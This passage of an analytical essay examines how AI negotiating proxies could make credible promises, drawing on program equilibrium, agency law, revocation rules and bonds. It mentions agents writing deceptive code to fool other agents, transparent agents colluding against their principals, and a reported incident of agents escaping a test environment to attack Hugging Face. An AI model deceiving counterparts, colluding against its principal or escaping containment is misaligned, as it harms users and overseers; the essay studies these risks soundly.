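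The certifier also needs to know when the proxy has changed. It could record a digital fingerprint of the model, system prompt and other software it tested, and the certificate would cover only that version. The deployer would have to report any new version before customers used it. A deployer that hosts the proxy could still run an unreported version, so the certifier would need access to the deployer's servers or technical proof of what software was running on them.

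Unannounced tests limit how long an unreported change can do harm. If a deployer handles 10,000 contracts a month and quietly introduces a shift of 5 percentage points towards publishers that pay it, it steers an extra 500 contracts a month. It could steer up to 1,500 between paired tests if the certifier runs them every three months, compared with 500 if the tests are monthly. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting the shift, two independent tests will both miss it one time in 25. Monthly testing seems worth the cost for a service of this size. For a small deployer with 50 customers, it would probably cost more than the harm it prevented, and checking the accounts once a year might be more sensible.

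A certificate of this kind would give Ruth a reason to choose one deployer over another, and it would give a regulator an early warning when a deployer lost its certificate. It would be less useful to the publisher, which wants to know whether the proxy will keep its promises, because a proxy that is completely loyal to Ruth might break one for her sake.

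## How acting through a proxy can make a promise credible

Before it relies on the proxy's promise, the publisher needs assurance that neither the proxy nor Ruth will change course later. Schelling (1956) explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* how an agent can provide this. He argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice, for example by using an agent with fixed instructions.

His example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He can announce that he won't go above $16,000, but the seller has little reason to believe him, because the buyer would rather pay $17,000 than lose the house. Suppose instead that the buyer is an agent, and that a board of directors has authorised him to pay no more than $16,000. The board can't meet again for several months, and the seller knows all this. The seller now has to accept $16,000 or find someone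 else. The agent gets a better price because he has less freedom than the board would have had.

Each fact in the example matters. If the seller can't see the agent's instructions, the limit is only something the agent claims, and any buyer could claim it. If the board can meet tomorrow, the seller can refuse and wait for it to raise the limit. And if the agent might exceed his authority, perhaps because he earns a fee on completed purchases, the seller can hold out for more. An agent therefore makes a promise credible when three conditions hold:

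1. The other side can see the agent's instructions.
2. The principal can't change them.
3. The agent will follow them.

A third party may also be able to undo a commitment. Schelling's buyer could bet someone $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000, so that going above that price would cost him an extra $5,000. But the seller could then offer the other bettor a modest sum to cancel the bet. Similarly, if Ruth's deployer can rewrite her proxy's instructions, the publisher could pay it to do so.

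Fixed instructions can also backfire. If the seller has already bound himself to accept no less than $19,000, there is no sale, even if both sides would have preferred a compromise. Two proxies with rigid limits could lose a deal in the same way.

Schelling also imagined a population in which only some people belong to a cult that treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If everyone knows who the members are, they have the advantage, because they can make final offers while everyone else can only bargain. AI agents with inspectable code could be in the members' position. Ruth would be an outsider if she negotiated in person, but a proxy might let her make final offers too.

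### Why two people defect

Schelling's buyer wants a larger share of a fixed gain, whereas Ruth and the publisher would both gain if they could trust each other over the autumn book. Ruth can keep her autumn free or take other work. The publisher can hold the whole book for her or split it among several translators. Each must decide without knowing the other's choice. The table gives Ruth's payoff first and the publisher's second.

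| | The publisher holds the book | The publisher splits the book |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth keeps her autumn free** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ruth takes other work** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the publisher holds the book for Ruth, she gets 5 by taking other work and 3 by keeping her autumn free. If the publisher splits the book, she gets 1 by taking other work and 0 by keeping her autumn free, because most of the job has gone elsewhere. So she does better by taking other work whatever the publisher does. The publisher's payoffs are symmetrical, so it splits the book. Each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if the publisher had held the book and Ruth had kept her autumn free.

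Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Keeping the autumn free and holding the book count as cooperating, and the alternatives count as defecting. A friendly conversation beforehand doesn't help, because making a promise doesn't change the payoffs.

A fixed instruction like the one Schelling's board gave would make things worse for Ruth. If the publisher could see that her proxy had to keep her autumn free, it would split the book and get 5, and she would get 0. She needs a proxy that cooperates only if the publisher's agent does. But the publisher wants the same protection, and it isn't obvious what happens when each agent's decision depends on the other's.

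### Programs that compare their text

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a simple way to make the two decisions depend on each other. Each player submits a computer program that will choose for her, and each program can read the other's text. Tennenholtz noted that people already used such software, sometimes called "proxies", to bid for them on eBay. His program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

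If Ruth and the publisher both submit this program, the texts match and each gets 3. If Ruth changes hers at all, the texts no longer match and the publisher's program defects. She can then get at most 1, by defecting too. The publisher is in the same position, so neither can gain by switching to another program. Tennenholtz calls such a set of programs a program equilibrium. Each program compares two files without having to predict the other's move, so the rule doesn't lead to an endless loop of predictions.

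The setting assumes all three conditions hold. The programs are visible to each other, the players can't alter them after submission, and the computer runs them as written.

Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that any payoffs the players' strategies can produce are possible in some program equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least her threat point. A player's threat point is the most she can secure when the others try to minimize her payoff. In Ruth's game, it is 1 for each side.

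This includes some unfair outcomes. Suppose the programs have Ruth always cooperate and the publisher cooperate half the time. Ruth averages 1.5 and the publisher 4. She still wouldn't gain by changing her program, because then she would get at most 1. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. The theorem shows that software can make a promise credible, but not which promise the parties will make. If the publisher presents its program first and refuses to consider another, Ruth may have to accept the version that favours the publisher.

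### Programs that predict each other

Two copies of Tennenholtz's program will defect against each other if one contains an extra space. Agents from different developers would never match, even if both were willing to cooperate, and updating one of two matching agents would end their cooperation. Later researchers therefore looked for programs that respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written.

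*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, nobody can exploit it, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate in return.

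When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, each program seems to be waiting for a proof about the other. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, resolves this. It says that if a system can prove "this statement is true if it is provable", then it can prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If a proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove that the statement is true if it is provable, so it can also prove the statement itself. Both programs therefore find a proof and cooperate. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that the argument still works when proofs have a maximum length, provided that the maximum is large enough.

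*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) describes another approach, based on simulation. The ε-grounded Fair Bot cooperates without running the other program with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action. Without the ε, two copies would simulate each other forever. If ε is 0.05, each run has a 1 in 20 chance of ending the chain, so the chain takes 20 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and each earlier one copies the program it simulated, so they all cooperate. A program that always defected against this bot would get 5 one time in 20 and 1 the rest of the time, for an average of 1.2, well below the 3 it could get by cooperating.

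Oesterheld shows that a simulating bot and a proof-based bot also cooperate with each other in equilibrium. This helps proxies because Ruth's deployer and the publisher's deployer may well choose different designs.

Negotiations with three or more sides are harder. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) shows that a program that simulates two others starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. When ε is 0.05, that average is 1.9, so the number of simulations nearly doubles at every level. The paper presents programs that do better, but proves that simulation can't achieve every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

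Each of these programs can read all of the other program, which real agents usually can't do. Duclaux and colleagues extended the theory to programs with partial information, such as which family of models the other side belongs to. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency increased both the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when more successful programs became more common. They regard this partly as a danger, because agents that are supposed to check one another could use transparency to collude. Ruth should worry about this too, because if her proxy can make a reliable deal with the publisher's agent, the two agents could also make one at her expense.

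### What the delegation theorems assume

Economists reached related results about human agents, whose pay affects how they act. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) showed that when players hire agents under contracts that everyone can see, the right contracts can make any Pareto optimal outcome the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse, and an equilibrium is subgame perfect if it doesn't rely on threats that a player wouldn't carry out.

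An agent's pay can help. Suppose Ruth's contract with her agent pays him a full fee if both sides cooperate, a small fee if both defect, and nothing otherwise. He does best by matching whatever he expects the publisher's agent to do. If the publisher sends an agent who will certainly defect, Ruth's agent defects too and the publisher gets 1. If the publisher's agent has the same contract, both agents can cooperate and each side gets 3. But they could also both defect, so this contract falls short of the theorem's result.

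The theorem's outcomes are optimal only for the players. Fershtman and colleagues demonstrate the theorem with two competing firms, and an outcome that suits both firms may be bad for their customers.

The promise's credibility depends on the contracts being visible. If the publisher can't see how Ruth pays her agent, Ruth can describe a cooperative contract and secretly sign a different one. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) found that hidden contracts can't work as commitments when it is common knowledge that some contract solves the usual problems between principal and agent, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort.

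But Katz adds that these conditions usually don't hold. Terms that a principal includes for ordinary reasons, such as motivating the agent or sharing risk, may then also commit the agent. For example, if translators' agents usually work for a flat fee, the publisher can guess that Ruth's agent would rather settle quickly than fight for months. A deployer's routine practices might have the same effect. If a deployer blocks its proxies from cancelling signed contracts because cancellations are expensive to process, the publisher has a reason to trust the proxy even without seeing the proxy's instructions.

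*A commitment can also depend on the other side's commitment*, as Tennenholtz's program does. Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet (2010) studied such conditional commitments without tying them to computer programs. According to *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, they proved a general theorem that covers correlated play, in which the players coordinate through a shared random event. Suppose Ruth and a colleague want the same book and will drive the rate down if both bid. They could let one coin toss decide who bids. If each tossed her own coin, both would bid a quarter of the time, and neither would bid a quarter of the time. The theorem assumes that commitments are binding, so it can't help a person who has no way to make one.

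#### Limiting the damage when bargaining fails

Proxies that can make binding promises could also reduce the harm from failed negotiations. Suppose Ruth's proxy and the publisher's agent disagree about who pays for late corrections, and each can hold firm or give way. If both give way, each side gets 2. If only one gives way, it gets 1 and the other gets 3. If both hold firm, they go to court and each side loses 4. This is a version of the game of Chicken, which has several equilibria. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) explains that this makes it hard to say whether the players would be better off in a different game.

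Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way to improve the outcome without predicting who will give way. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes their approach, in which the principals have their agents play a game with altered payoffs. The principals choose these payoffs so that nobody ends up worse off, whatever would have happened in the original game. For example, Ruth and the publisher might agree that if both agents hold firm, a mediator will settle the dispute and each side will get 0 instead of −4.

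This works only if the agents keep bargaining as though a clash would end up in court. In the equilibrium where both sides randomise, each holds firm one time in six and receives an average payoff of about 1.83. If the agents bargain the same way but the mediator settles their clashes, the average rises to about 1.94. If they take the cheap mediator into account, each holds firm half the time and the average falls to 1.5.

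The approach therefore relies on an assumption, stated formally in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), that players treat two games with the same structure the same way if neither contains an action that is always worse than another. People might find it hard to bargain as if the mediator didn't exist, but a program with fixed instructions could do it. The paper is about commitments that others can verify afterwards, which might suit agents whose code the other side can't read in advance.

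### Lawyers with reputations

People already use agents whose incentives make a promise or threat more believable. Schelling noted that an insurance company can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than a driver can, because the company has to protect its reputation for later cases. Gilson and Mnookin (1994), in *Disputing Through Agents*, argued that a lawyer's reputation could similarly help two hostile clients cooperate.

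In their example, Able and Baker are in a dispute over $100, and each has some information that would hurt his own case. If both disclose everything, the judge gives each $50. If both hide what they can, each spends $15 forcing the other to reveal some of it and ends up with $35. If only one hides information, he gets $70 and the other gets $15. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each man gets more by hiding information whether or not the other does, so both hide it.

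A contract to cooperate wouldn't help much, because a judge may be unable to verify that one party has been obstructive, even if both parties know it. Ruth's promise to give the book her full attention is hard to enforce for the same reason. A lawsuit involves many smaller decisions, but that doesn't help either. If both sides can foresee the last decision, they will defect there, which removes the reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the start.

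Now suppose some lawyers have a reputation for cooperating. Each client chooses a lawyer and reveals the choice before the case begins. If one client has picked a cooperative lawyer and the other has hired an aggressive one, whom Gilson and Mnookin call a gladiator, the first client can switch at no cost. After that, nobody can change lawyers. Picking a cooperative lawyer first is therefore safe, and if both clients do it, each gets $50.

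Gilson and Mnookin argue that real litigation comes fairly close to meeting these assumptions, and each of Schelling's conditions has a counterpart there. The lawyer's name is on the first documents in the case, so the other side can see whom the client chose. The client can dismiss the lawyer at any time, but would have to pay another one to learn the case, which costs more as the case goes on. The lawyer keeps cooperating because future clients will pay for a lawyer with a reputation for cooperation.

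The arrangement can fail if the lawyers prolong the fight to earn more from it, or if a client persuades a cooperative lawyer to turn aggressive when the stakes are high enough. A deployer with thousands of customers could build a similar reputation for proxies that keep their promises, but it would face the same kinds of temptation. For example, one very valuable customer might be worth more to it than its reputation.

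Gilson and Mnookin found that some elite family lawyers in California tended to cooperate, whereas commercial litigators had a reputation for becoming more adversarial. They suggest that the size of the legal market and the complexity of the work affect how well reputations work. The contrast fits the theory but doesn't prove it, since family and commercial lawyers differ in many other ways.

*Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?* (Croson and Mnookin, 1997) reports an experiment with 86 Harvard law students. Each student chose an agent to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for real money. One agent always cooperated, another always defected, and a third played a mixture of the two that the student specified. Forty-six of the students, but not the other 40, could change their choice if they had picked the cooperative agent and their opponent hadn't.

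| | Simple choice | Choice with a chance to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Students who first chose the cooperative agent | 17.5% | 76.1% |
| Cooperative moves | 39.0% | 80.4% |

All nine students who got the chance to switch took it. This suggests that the others chose the cooperative agent because they could do so safely, not simply because they were generous.

The experiment's "lawyers" were fixed rules that couldn't be bribed or switch strategies, so it didn't test whether real lawyers protect their reputations. It is better evidence about proxies with fixed policies than about lawyers. It suggests that people will choose a cooperative agent if they can see what the other side has chosen and back out in time. Croson and Mnookin acknowledge that these conditions are demanding.

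Agents can also make a dispute worse. Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013), in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, ask whether hiring a lawyer is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side hires one to exploit the other or to avoid being exploited. If proxies have the same effect, Ruth and the publisher could each pay for a proxy and end up no better off than if neither had one.

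### Language models that read each other's code

Until recently, researchers studied program equilibrium mostly in theory, with programs they had written themselves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could read and write such programs. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated.

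The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and replaced informative class names. Its accuracy fell only to 84.2% when they replaced every name with meaningless text, which suggests it was following the logic of the code. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance.

A reader doesn't have to be perfect to make honesty worthwhile. Suppose the publisher's agent cooperates whenever it judges that Ruth's program will, and it judges correctly with probability *a*. An honest program gets 3 if the agent reads it correctly and 0 if it doesn't, so it averages 3*a*. A program designed to cheat gets 1 if the agent catches it and 5 if it doesn't, an average of *a* + 5(1 − *a*). Honesty pays when

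3*a* > 5 − 4*a*,

which means *a* has to be above 5/7, or about 71%. At 88% accuracy, the honest program averages 2.64 and the cheat 1.48.

This calculation assumes that a cheating program is no harder to read than an honest one. But someone who wants to cheat can keep rewriting a program until the reader misjudges it, and the strategies in the test came from a public library whose contributors weren't trying to fool a language model.

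Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner therefore also had agents write programs for each other. In each of ten rounds, two agents based on the model Kimi K2 each saw its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one. The new programs could read each other before playing a ten-move game. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score honestly, some to deceive where it helped, and some only to maximise their score. One of the games was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Ruth's.

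The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they didn't do substantially better than their opponents. The honest agents relied heavily on countermeasures and were the main users of direct imitation. This is encouraging for Ruth, because an agent that refused to deceive could still protect itself. However, both sides used the same model. If the publisher's agent were much better at writing deceptive code than Ruth's proxy was at reading it, she might do worse. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier study in which transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) did not converge on cooperation.

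*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* likewise uses language models as "approximate interpreters" to read strategies written as code. A model can handle differences in wording that would make an exact-match test fail, but its judgment is an estimate and lacks the certainty of DupocBot's proof.

### What a model's weights reveal

In these experiments, the language model writes a short program, and the program makes the moves. Ruth's proxy, like most current AI agents, instead makes its decisions directly with a neural network. The instructions that matter are spread across the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these weights opaque compared with code.

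At present, weights allow very little of the inspection the theory needs. The publisher usually can't see them, since, as Duclaux and colleagues note, people can often question a deployed model without access to its weights. Even with access, the publisher would have no practical way to prove that a large language model will keep Ruth's promise in October. DupocBot needs a precise program it can prove things about, and billions of weights don't provide one. Tools for looking inside models are still unreliable, as the hidden-behaviour audits by Sheshadri and colleagues showed.

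Weights do allow an exact comparison, so a digital fingerprint of them could show that Ruth's proxy and the publisher's agent run the same model, much as Tennenholtz's programs compare their text. But, as with a certificate of loyalty, the fingerprint would also have to cover the system prompt, memory and tools, and some of that material will always differ because the two agents represent different people.

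A more practical design would separate negotiating from promising. Ruth's proxy would use a language model to discuss terms, then submit a short program that controls what the proxy may sign. The program could refuse every other job for October unless the publisher cancels the book, and the publisher's agent could read that rule before agreeing. This would work only if every contract signed on Ruth's behalf had to go through the program. Even then, the program couldn't stop her from taking another job in person or make her give the book her full attention. She may also be entitled to withdraw the proxy's authority.

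## Revocation, override and the conflict between loyalty and commitment

Suppose Ruth's proxy signs for the autumn book in March. In October a drug company offers her $4,000 more than the book pays for the same weeks, and she tells the proxy to accept. A proxy loyal to her at that moment takes the drug company's job, and the publisher loses its translator. A proxy that refuses keeps the promise but acts against her wishes. The publisher can foresee this in March, so the more loyal it thinks the proxy is, the less it can rely on the proxy's promises.

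This conflict can arise even if everyone in the example is honest. On Schelling's account, an agent makes a promise credible only if the principal can't change its instructions, but under the duty of loyalty she can change them whenever she likes. The proxy has to obey her lawful instructions, and her instruction in October is probably lawful, because breaking a contract may cost her money but isn't normally a crime.

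### Whether loyalty includes an interest in being trusted

A defender of fiduciary proxies could answer that the proxy owes loyalty to Ruth's interests, which include being trusted. Suppose other publishers would hear about the broken promise and offer her terms worth $1,500 a year less for the next four years. Taking the drug company's job would then gain her $4,000 and cost her $6,000. A loyal proxy would tell her so, and she would probably keep her promise.

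This works less well for a one-off deal. Suppose the publisher is closing down after this book, the contract is confidential, and suing Ruth would cost more than the publisher could recover. The publisher's trust benefited Ruth in March, when it won her the contract. By October she has nothing more to gain from it, and the $4,000 is still on offer. She may want to keep her word anyway, as many people would, and a loyal proxy would respect that. But the publisher can't tell in March whether she will.

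The defender could also say that the proxy should follow whichever policy is best for Ruth over the whole deal. With the earlier payoffs, Ruth gets 3 if the publisher can count on her and 1 if it can't, so a fixed policy of keeping promises serves her well even in a one-off deal. That is true in March, but in October the policy costs her $4,000 and gets her nothing she doesn't already have, so the proxy would be serving her earlier wishes at the expense of her present ones. The argument also assumes the publisher can see the policy and Ruth can't change it. Otherwise, her most profitable policy is to look like someone who keeps promises and then take the drug company's money.

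A better argument relies on the deployer's reputation. The deal may be a one-off for Ruth, but the deployer signs thousands of contracts, and publishers will trust its proxies less if they help customers break them. But if the deployer refuses to help Ruth in order to protect its other business, it has a conflict of interest and needs her informed consent. It could get that consent by telling her before she signs up that its proxies never accept work that conflicts with a contract they have already signed for her. This limits the service in the same way as a rule against giving tax advice, and she can choose another deployer if she dislikes it. She can also still ring the drug company and accept the job herself.

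### What a principal can take back

Under section 3.10 of the Restatement, a principal can end an agent's authority by telling the agent that she revokes it, "notwithstanding any agreement" between them. If Ruth promised the deployer not to revoke until December, she could still revoke in October. She might owe the deployer compensation, but it could no longer act for her. The rule follows from the principal's right to control her agent, since she would have little control over an agent she couldn't dismiss.

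Revocation doesn't undo what the agent has already done. The American Law Institute defines actual authority by what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants when it acts. A contract that the proxy had authority to sign in March therefore still binds Ruth in October, and she has to perform it, negotiate a release or pay for the breach.

A principal may have to honour a contract that her proxy signs after she revokes its authority. Suppose she revokes it at 9:00, and at 9:30 a copy of the proxy that is still running signs a contract with a publisher that doesn't know about the revocation. Under the Restatement, the proxy's apparent authority lasts until the publisher can no longer reasonably believe that the proxy acts for her. Under California's Civil Code, as FindLaw reproduces it, a deal made in good faith binds the principal if the other side had no actual knowledge of the revocation.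 These tests could give different results if the publisher could have checked a live register of revoked credentials but didn't. A court might then find its belief unreasonable even though it had no actual knowledge of the revocation. The California rule also covers death, so if a proxy booked a holiday the day after its principal died, her heirs might have to pay.

So Ruth can already make a legal promise that outlasts her proxy's authority, though the publisher may not find it worth suing her if she breaks it. Revocation weakens a commitment more when it exists inside the proxy, such as a program that turns down every other job for October. Ruth can withdraw the proxy's authority and deal with the drug company without it.

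### Powers that survive revocation

Some powers survive revocation. Under section 3.12, a "power given as security" lets its holder change the grantor's legal position for the benefit of the holder or a third party. It must be meant to protect a property right or secure the performance of a duty. The grantor must give it when that right or duty arises, or in return for something.

Suppose Ruth deposits $2,700 with an escrow company, which holds money for both sides of a deal. She authorises the company to pay the money to the publisher if the translation hasn't arrived by 1 December. This power secures her duty to the publisher and exists for the publisher's benefit, so a court could well treat it as irrevocable. Under section 3.13, it would then continue even if Ruth changed her mind or lost mental capacity. It would end when she delivered the translation, when payment became illegal or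 impossible, or when the publisher gave up the power. It might also end if she died, since her duty to translate the book in person would presumably end too.

The deployer can't make its own authority irrevocable by calling it a power given as security. Such a power has to secure a duty separate from those the principal owes the agent within the agency relationship, which seems to rule out Ruth's duty to pay her subscription.

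Company law has a similar exception. A "proxy" is someone with authority to vote another person's shares, and the Restatement allows this authority to be irrevocable if it complies with the relevant legislation. According to an opinion on the Delaware Courts website, a shareholder who can't dismiss the proxy gives up her oversight, so the proxy's interests are more likely to diverge from hers. Delaware therefore allows irrevocable authority only if the language is plain and unambiguous and the proxy has a legally sufficient interest of its own in the matter.

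In both cases, the law makes a power irrevocable because someone other than the principal has a stake in it. It doesn't create a loyal agent that the principal can't dismiss. If Ruth's deployer held the power over her deposit, it would be acting for the publisher against Ruth, its own customer, and would need her informed consent. It would be simpler to leave the proxy revocable and loyal to Ruth, and give the power over the deposit to an escrow company that represents neither side.

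### Revocation under the AI AGENT Act

The AI AGENT Act would let an agent access platforms only if the user can revoke its authority. Under the June draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, the Federal Trade Commission would have to ensure that users can easily revoke that authority and that platforms learn of the revocation promptly. A platform could then deny the agent access. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would choose or develop standards for communicating revocations and putting them into effect in real time.

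This would protect users against companies that want a lasting hold over them. A ticket seller, for example, might offer 20% off to anyone who gives an agent irrevocable authority to renew a membership for three years. Such an agent wouldn't meet the bill's definition, so it would have no right of access.

The same protection limits what an agent can promise. Suppose Ruth uses such an agent on a freelance marketplace large enough for the bill to cover. The agent can't truthfully tell a client that it will keep Ruth's October free whatever she says later, because it would have to follow her new instructions, and she can't waive that duty in advance. Passing its authority to another company's agent wouldn't avoid the problem, since Ruth must be able to revoke that authorisation too.

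The draft doesn't cancel contracts that an agent has already signed, or reverse payments that it made on the user's instructions. A client who wanted security from Ruth could therefore still ask for a deposit. That balance seems reasonable, because users most need protection from the companies most able to demand irrevocable authority. Ruth's direct negotiations with the publisher would probably fall outside the bill, so the ordinary law of revocation would apply to them.

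### What unreliable promises cost

The cost of being able to back out depends on how often people do it. Suppose the publisher earns 3 from a deal that the other side keeps and 0 from one that it breaks. A translation company's AI agent breaks its deals with probability 0.01, and a person behind a proxy breaks hers with probability 0.10. These probabilities are invented, but they show how the cost arises. The publisher can expect

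0.99 × 3 = 2.97 from the AI agent, and

0.90 × 3 = 2.70 from the person.

To make the publisher an equally good offer, Ruth has to concede the difference of 0.27, which is 9% of what the publisher gets when she keeps the deal. If one unit is $1,000, she gives up $270 on a deal worth $3,000 to the publisher.

The concession is 0.27 only if the publisher gets it whatever happens, as with a payment in advance. If it is a discount that the publisher gets only when Ruth delivers, it has to be 0.30, because there is a one-in-ten chance that she won't.

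The concession also grows if a broken promise harms the other party. Suppose the publisher loses 2 when Ruth drops the book, because it has already paid for printing and publicity. The expected values become 2.95 and 2.50, and she has to concede 0.45, or 15% of the deal's value.

Most of Ruth's concession may be due to other people's unreliability. If she broke only 2% of her promises and the publisher knew this, she would have to concede just 0.03. The publisher wants 0.27 because it can't distinguish her from the average person represented by a proxy. A track record that publishers could verify would then reduce her concession by 0.24.

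The figure for the AI agent is more doubtful because the translation company owns the agent and can presumably change its instructions when a better offer arrives in October. If the company did this in one deal out of 20, the publisher would expect 2.85 from it, and Ruth's concession would fall to 0.15, or 5%. The full 9% therefore depends on the company being unwilling or unable to override its own agent.

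### Promises a proxy can keep by itself

The chance that Ruth breaks a promise also depends on what she has promised, since her proxy can carry out some promises without her.

| Promise | What the proxy can do alone | What still depends on Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Pay from an account it controls | Leaving the money there until payment is due |
| Disclosure | Send the publisher records or a sample translation | Having given the proxy accurate material |
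| Software access | Give the publisher a key to her database of legal terms | Not cancelling the key or deleting the database |
| Work | Block out October and decline other offers | Translating the book |
| A vote | Cast it, if the rules allow a representative | Casting it as promised, if she must vote in person |
| Silence | Keep its own copy private or delete it | Not telling anyone what she knows |

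Even when a proxy can carry out a promise, the promise is secure only if the proxy does so before Ruth can intervene. A deposit paid in March is already with the publisher, but if the proxy promises to pay in October, Ruth can revoke its authority or empty the account in September. Promises that depend on software access have the same problem, because a key that works today may not work next week.

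Some promises can't be carried out by an agent. Under the American Law Institute's rule, an agent's performance of a nondelegable act doesn't count as the principal's. A publisher that hired Ruth for her own style would not have to accept a translation by her proxy, however good it was. People can usually delegate their vote at a company meeting, but usually not in a national election.

Ruth can sometimes move a promise from the lower half of the table to the upper half. If her proxy alone reads an unreleased manuscript and then provably forgets it, as Kapoor and colleagues imagine, she has nothing to reveal. She can also back a promise of work with a deposit. But if she then breaks the promise, the publisher gets money instead of a translation and may still have no book to sell at Christmas.

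### Keeping a human override

The promises a proxy can keep most reliably can also do the most harm if it makes them by mistake. For example, once it has sent Ruth's private records to the publisher, revocation can't make the publisher forget them.

One safety reason for letting people stop their agents is that agents can make mistakes that lose money. Desai and Riedl recount how the AI company Anthropic let an agent run a small shop. The agent turned down good offers, was tricked into stocking tungsten cubes and sold goods at a loss. The agent's owner could end this experiment, but an owner who had given such an agent irrevocable authority for a year would have had to keep paying for its mistakes.

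If Kolt is right to doubt that the usual remedies of agency law will work on AI agents, the ability to stop an agent matters even more. But this ability isn't a complete safeguard because, as Desai and Riedl point out, dismissing an agent for misconduct only prevents future harm.

Outsiders are also at risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that platforms need to be able to revoke malicious agents' access, and advises companies to give agents as few privileges as possible and keep meaningful human oversight. Those agents were being tested for their abilities, not negotiating for translators, but the incident is a good reason not to build any agent that its operator can't stop.

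However, stopping a proxy is different from escaping its promises. Ruth should always be able to stop her proxy, but that doesn't mean she should get her deposit back when she does. This distinction helps compare ways to make her promises more credible.

#### Cooling-off and notice periods

A cooling-off period lets Ruth cancel a contract without penalty for, say, two days after her proxy signs it. That gives her time to catch mistakes, such as the proxy promising the wrong autumn, and the publisher loses little by waiting two days to announce the book. But the period will have ended long before the drug company makes its offer seven months later.

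A notice period would help. Suppose Ruth can withdraw at any time but must give the publisher four weeks' notice, which lets it find another translator and earn 1.5 instead of 0. The publisher can then expect 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 2.85 from the deal, and Ruth's concession falls from 0.27 to 0.12, or 4%.

The four weeks should apply only to her duty to the publisher. If they also delayed the end of the proxy's authority, a hacked proxy could keep signing contracts for a month after she tried to stop it. The 60-second limit in Loyal Agents' sample authorisation file is much more suitable for ending that authority.

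#### Limited irrevocable mandates

Ruth could also give someone an irrevocable mandate, but limit it to one act in one deal, with a maximum sum and an end date. The escrow company's power over her $2,700 is an example. If the proxy has made a terrible contract, she can lose the $2,700 and perhaps a lawsuit, but the mandate doesn't let anyone sign another contract for her.

The mandate also needs an exit for cases such as fraud, a hacked proxy or serious illness. If Ruth alone decided whether she was too ill to work, the publisher would gain little from the mandate. An independent arbitrator could decide instead. There would still be a human override, but Ruth would have to persuade the arbitrator to use it. If the arbitrator released people from 3% of their deals and they kept the rest, the publisher could expect 0.97 × 3 = 2.91, and Ruth would have to concede only 0.06, or 2%.

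Making the proxy's own authority irrevocable for the autumn would be a mistake. A court would probably let Ruth revoke it anyway, but until it did, she would have no quick way to stop a proxy that had started to misbehave if the deployer respected the arrangement.

#### Bonds

A bond is money that Ruth forfeits if she breaks her promise. If the publisher receives a $2,700 bond whenever she does, and she still breaks one promise in ten, it can expect

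0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2.7 = 2.97,

which is as much as it expects from the AI agent. Ruth no longer has to concede anything on the price. If she actually breaks only 2% of her promises, the bond costs her $54 on average, plus whatever she could have earned on the money in the meantime. Without it, she would have conceded $270. The bond is therefore a good deal for reliable people, even if the publisher can't tell who they are.

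The $2,700 bond also leaves the proxy free to be loyal to Ruth. When the drug company offers her an extra $4,000 in October, the proxy can tell her that she would forfeit the bond and still be $1,300 better off. If she accepts, the publisher gets $2,700 instead of the $3,000 it would have earned from the book. A bond of more than $4,000 would have kept her on the job, but it would also have cost her more if the proxy had made the promise by mistake.

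A bond can cover only what someone can check. An escrow company can check whether a translation arrived by 1 December, but not whether Ruth gave the book her full attention. If the publisher decides that, it has a reason to claim she didn't. Ruth also needs $2,700 to spare in March, before the publisher has paid her anything.

A bond held by an escrow company, with an arbitrator for emergencies, seems the best of these options for promises that someone can check. It makes Ruth's promise more credible without stopping her from dismissing her proxy. The translation company should face the same choice. If safety rules required every company to be able to stop its AI agent, the publisher would have to allow for the chance that the company would intervene, and might reasonably ask it for a bond too.

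## What happens when everyone has a proxy but the proxies are unequal

Ruth can post a $2,700 bond only if she has the money. A translator without savings has to concede something on the price instead, however loyal her proxy is, and she may also have to settle for a cheaper proxy. Once most people deal with one another through proxies, what each person gets will depend partly on how their proxy compares with the other side's.

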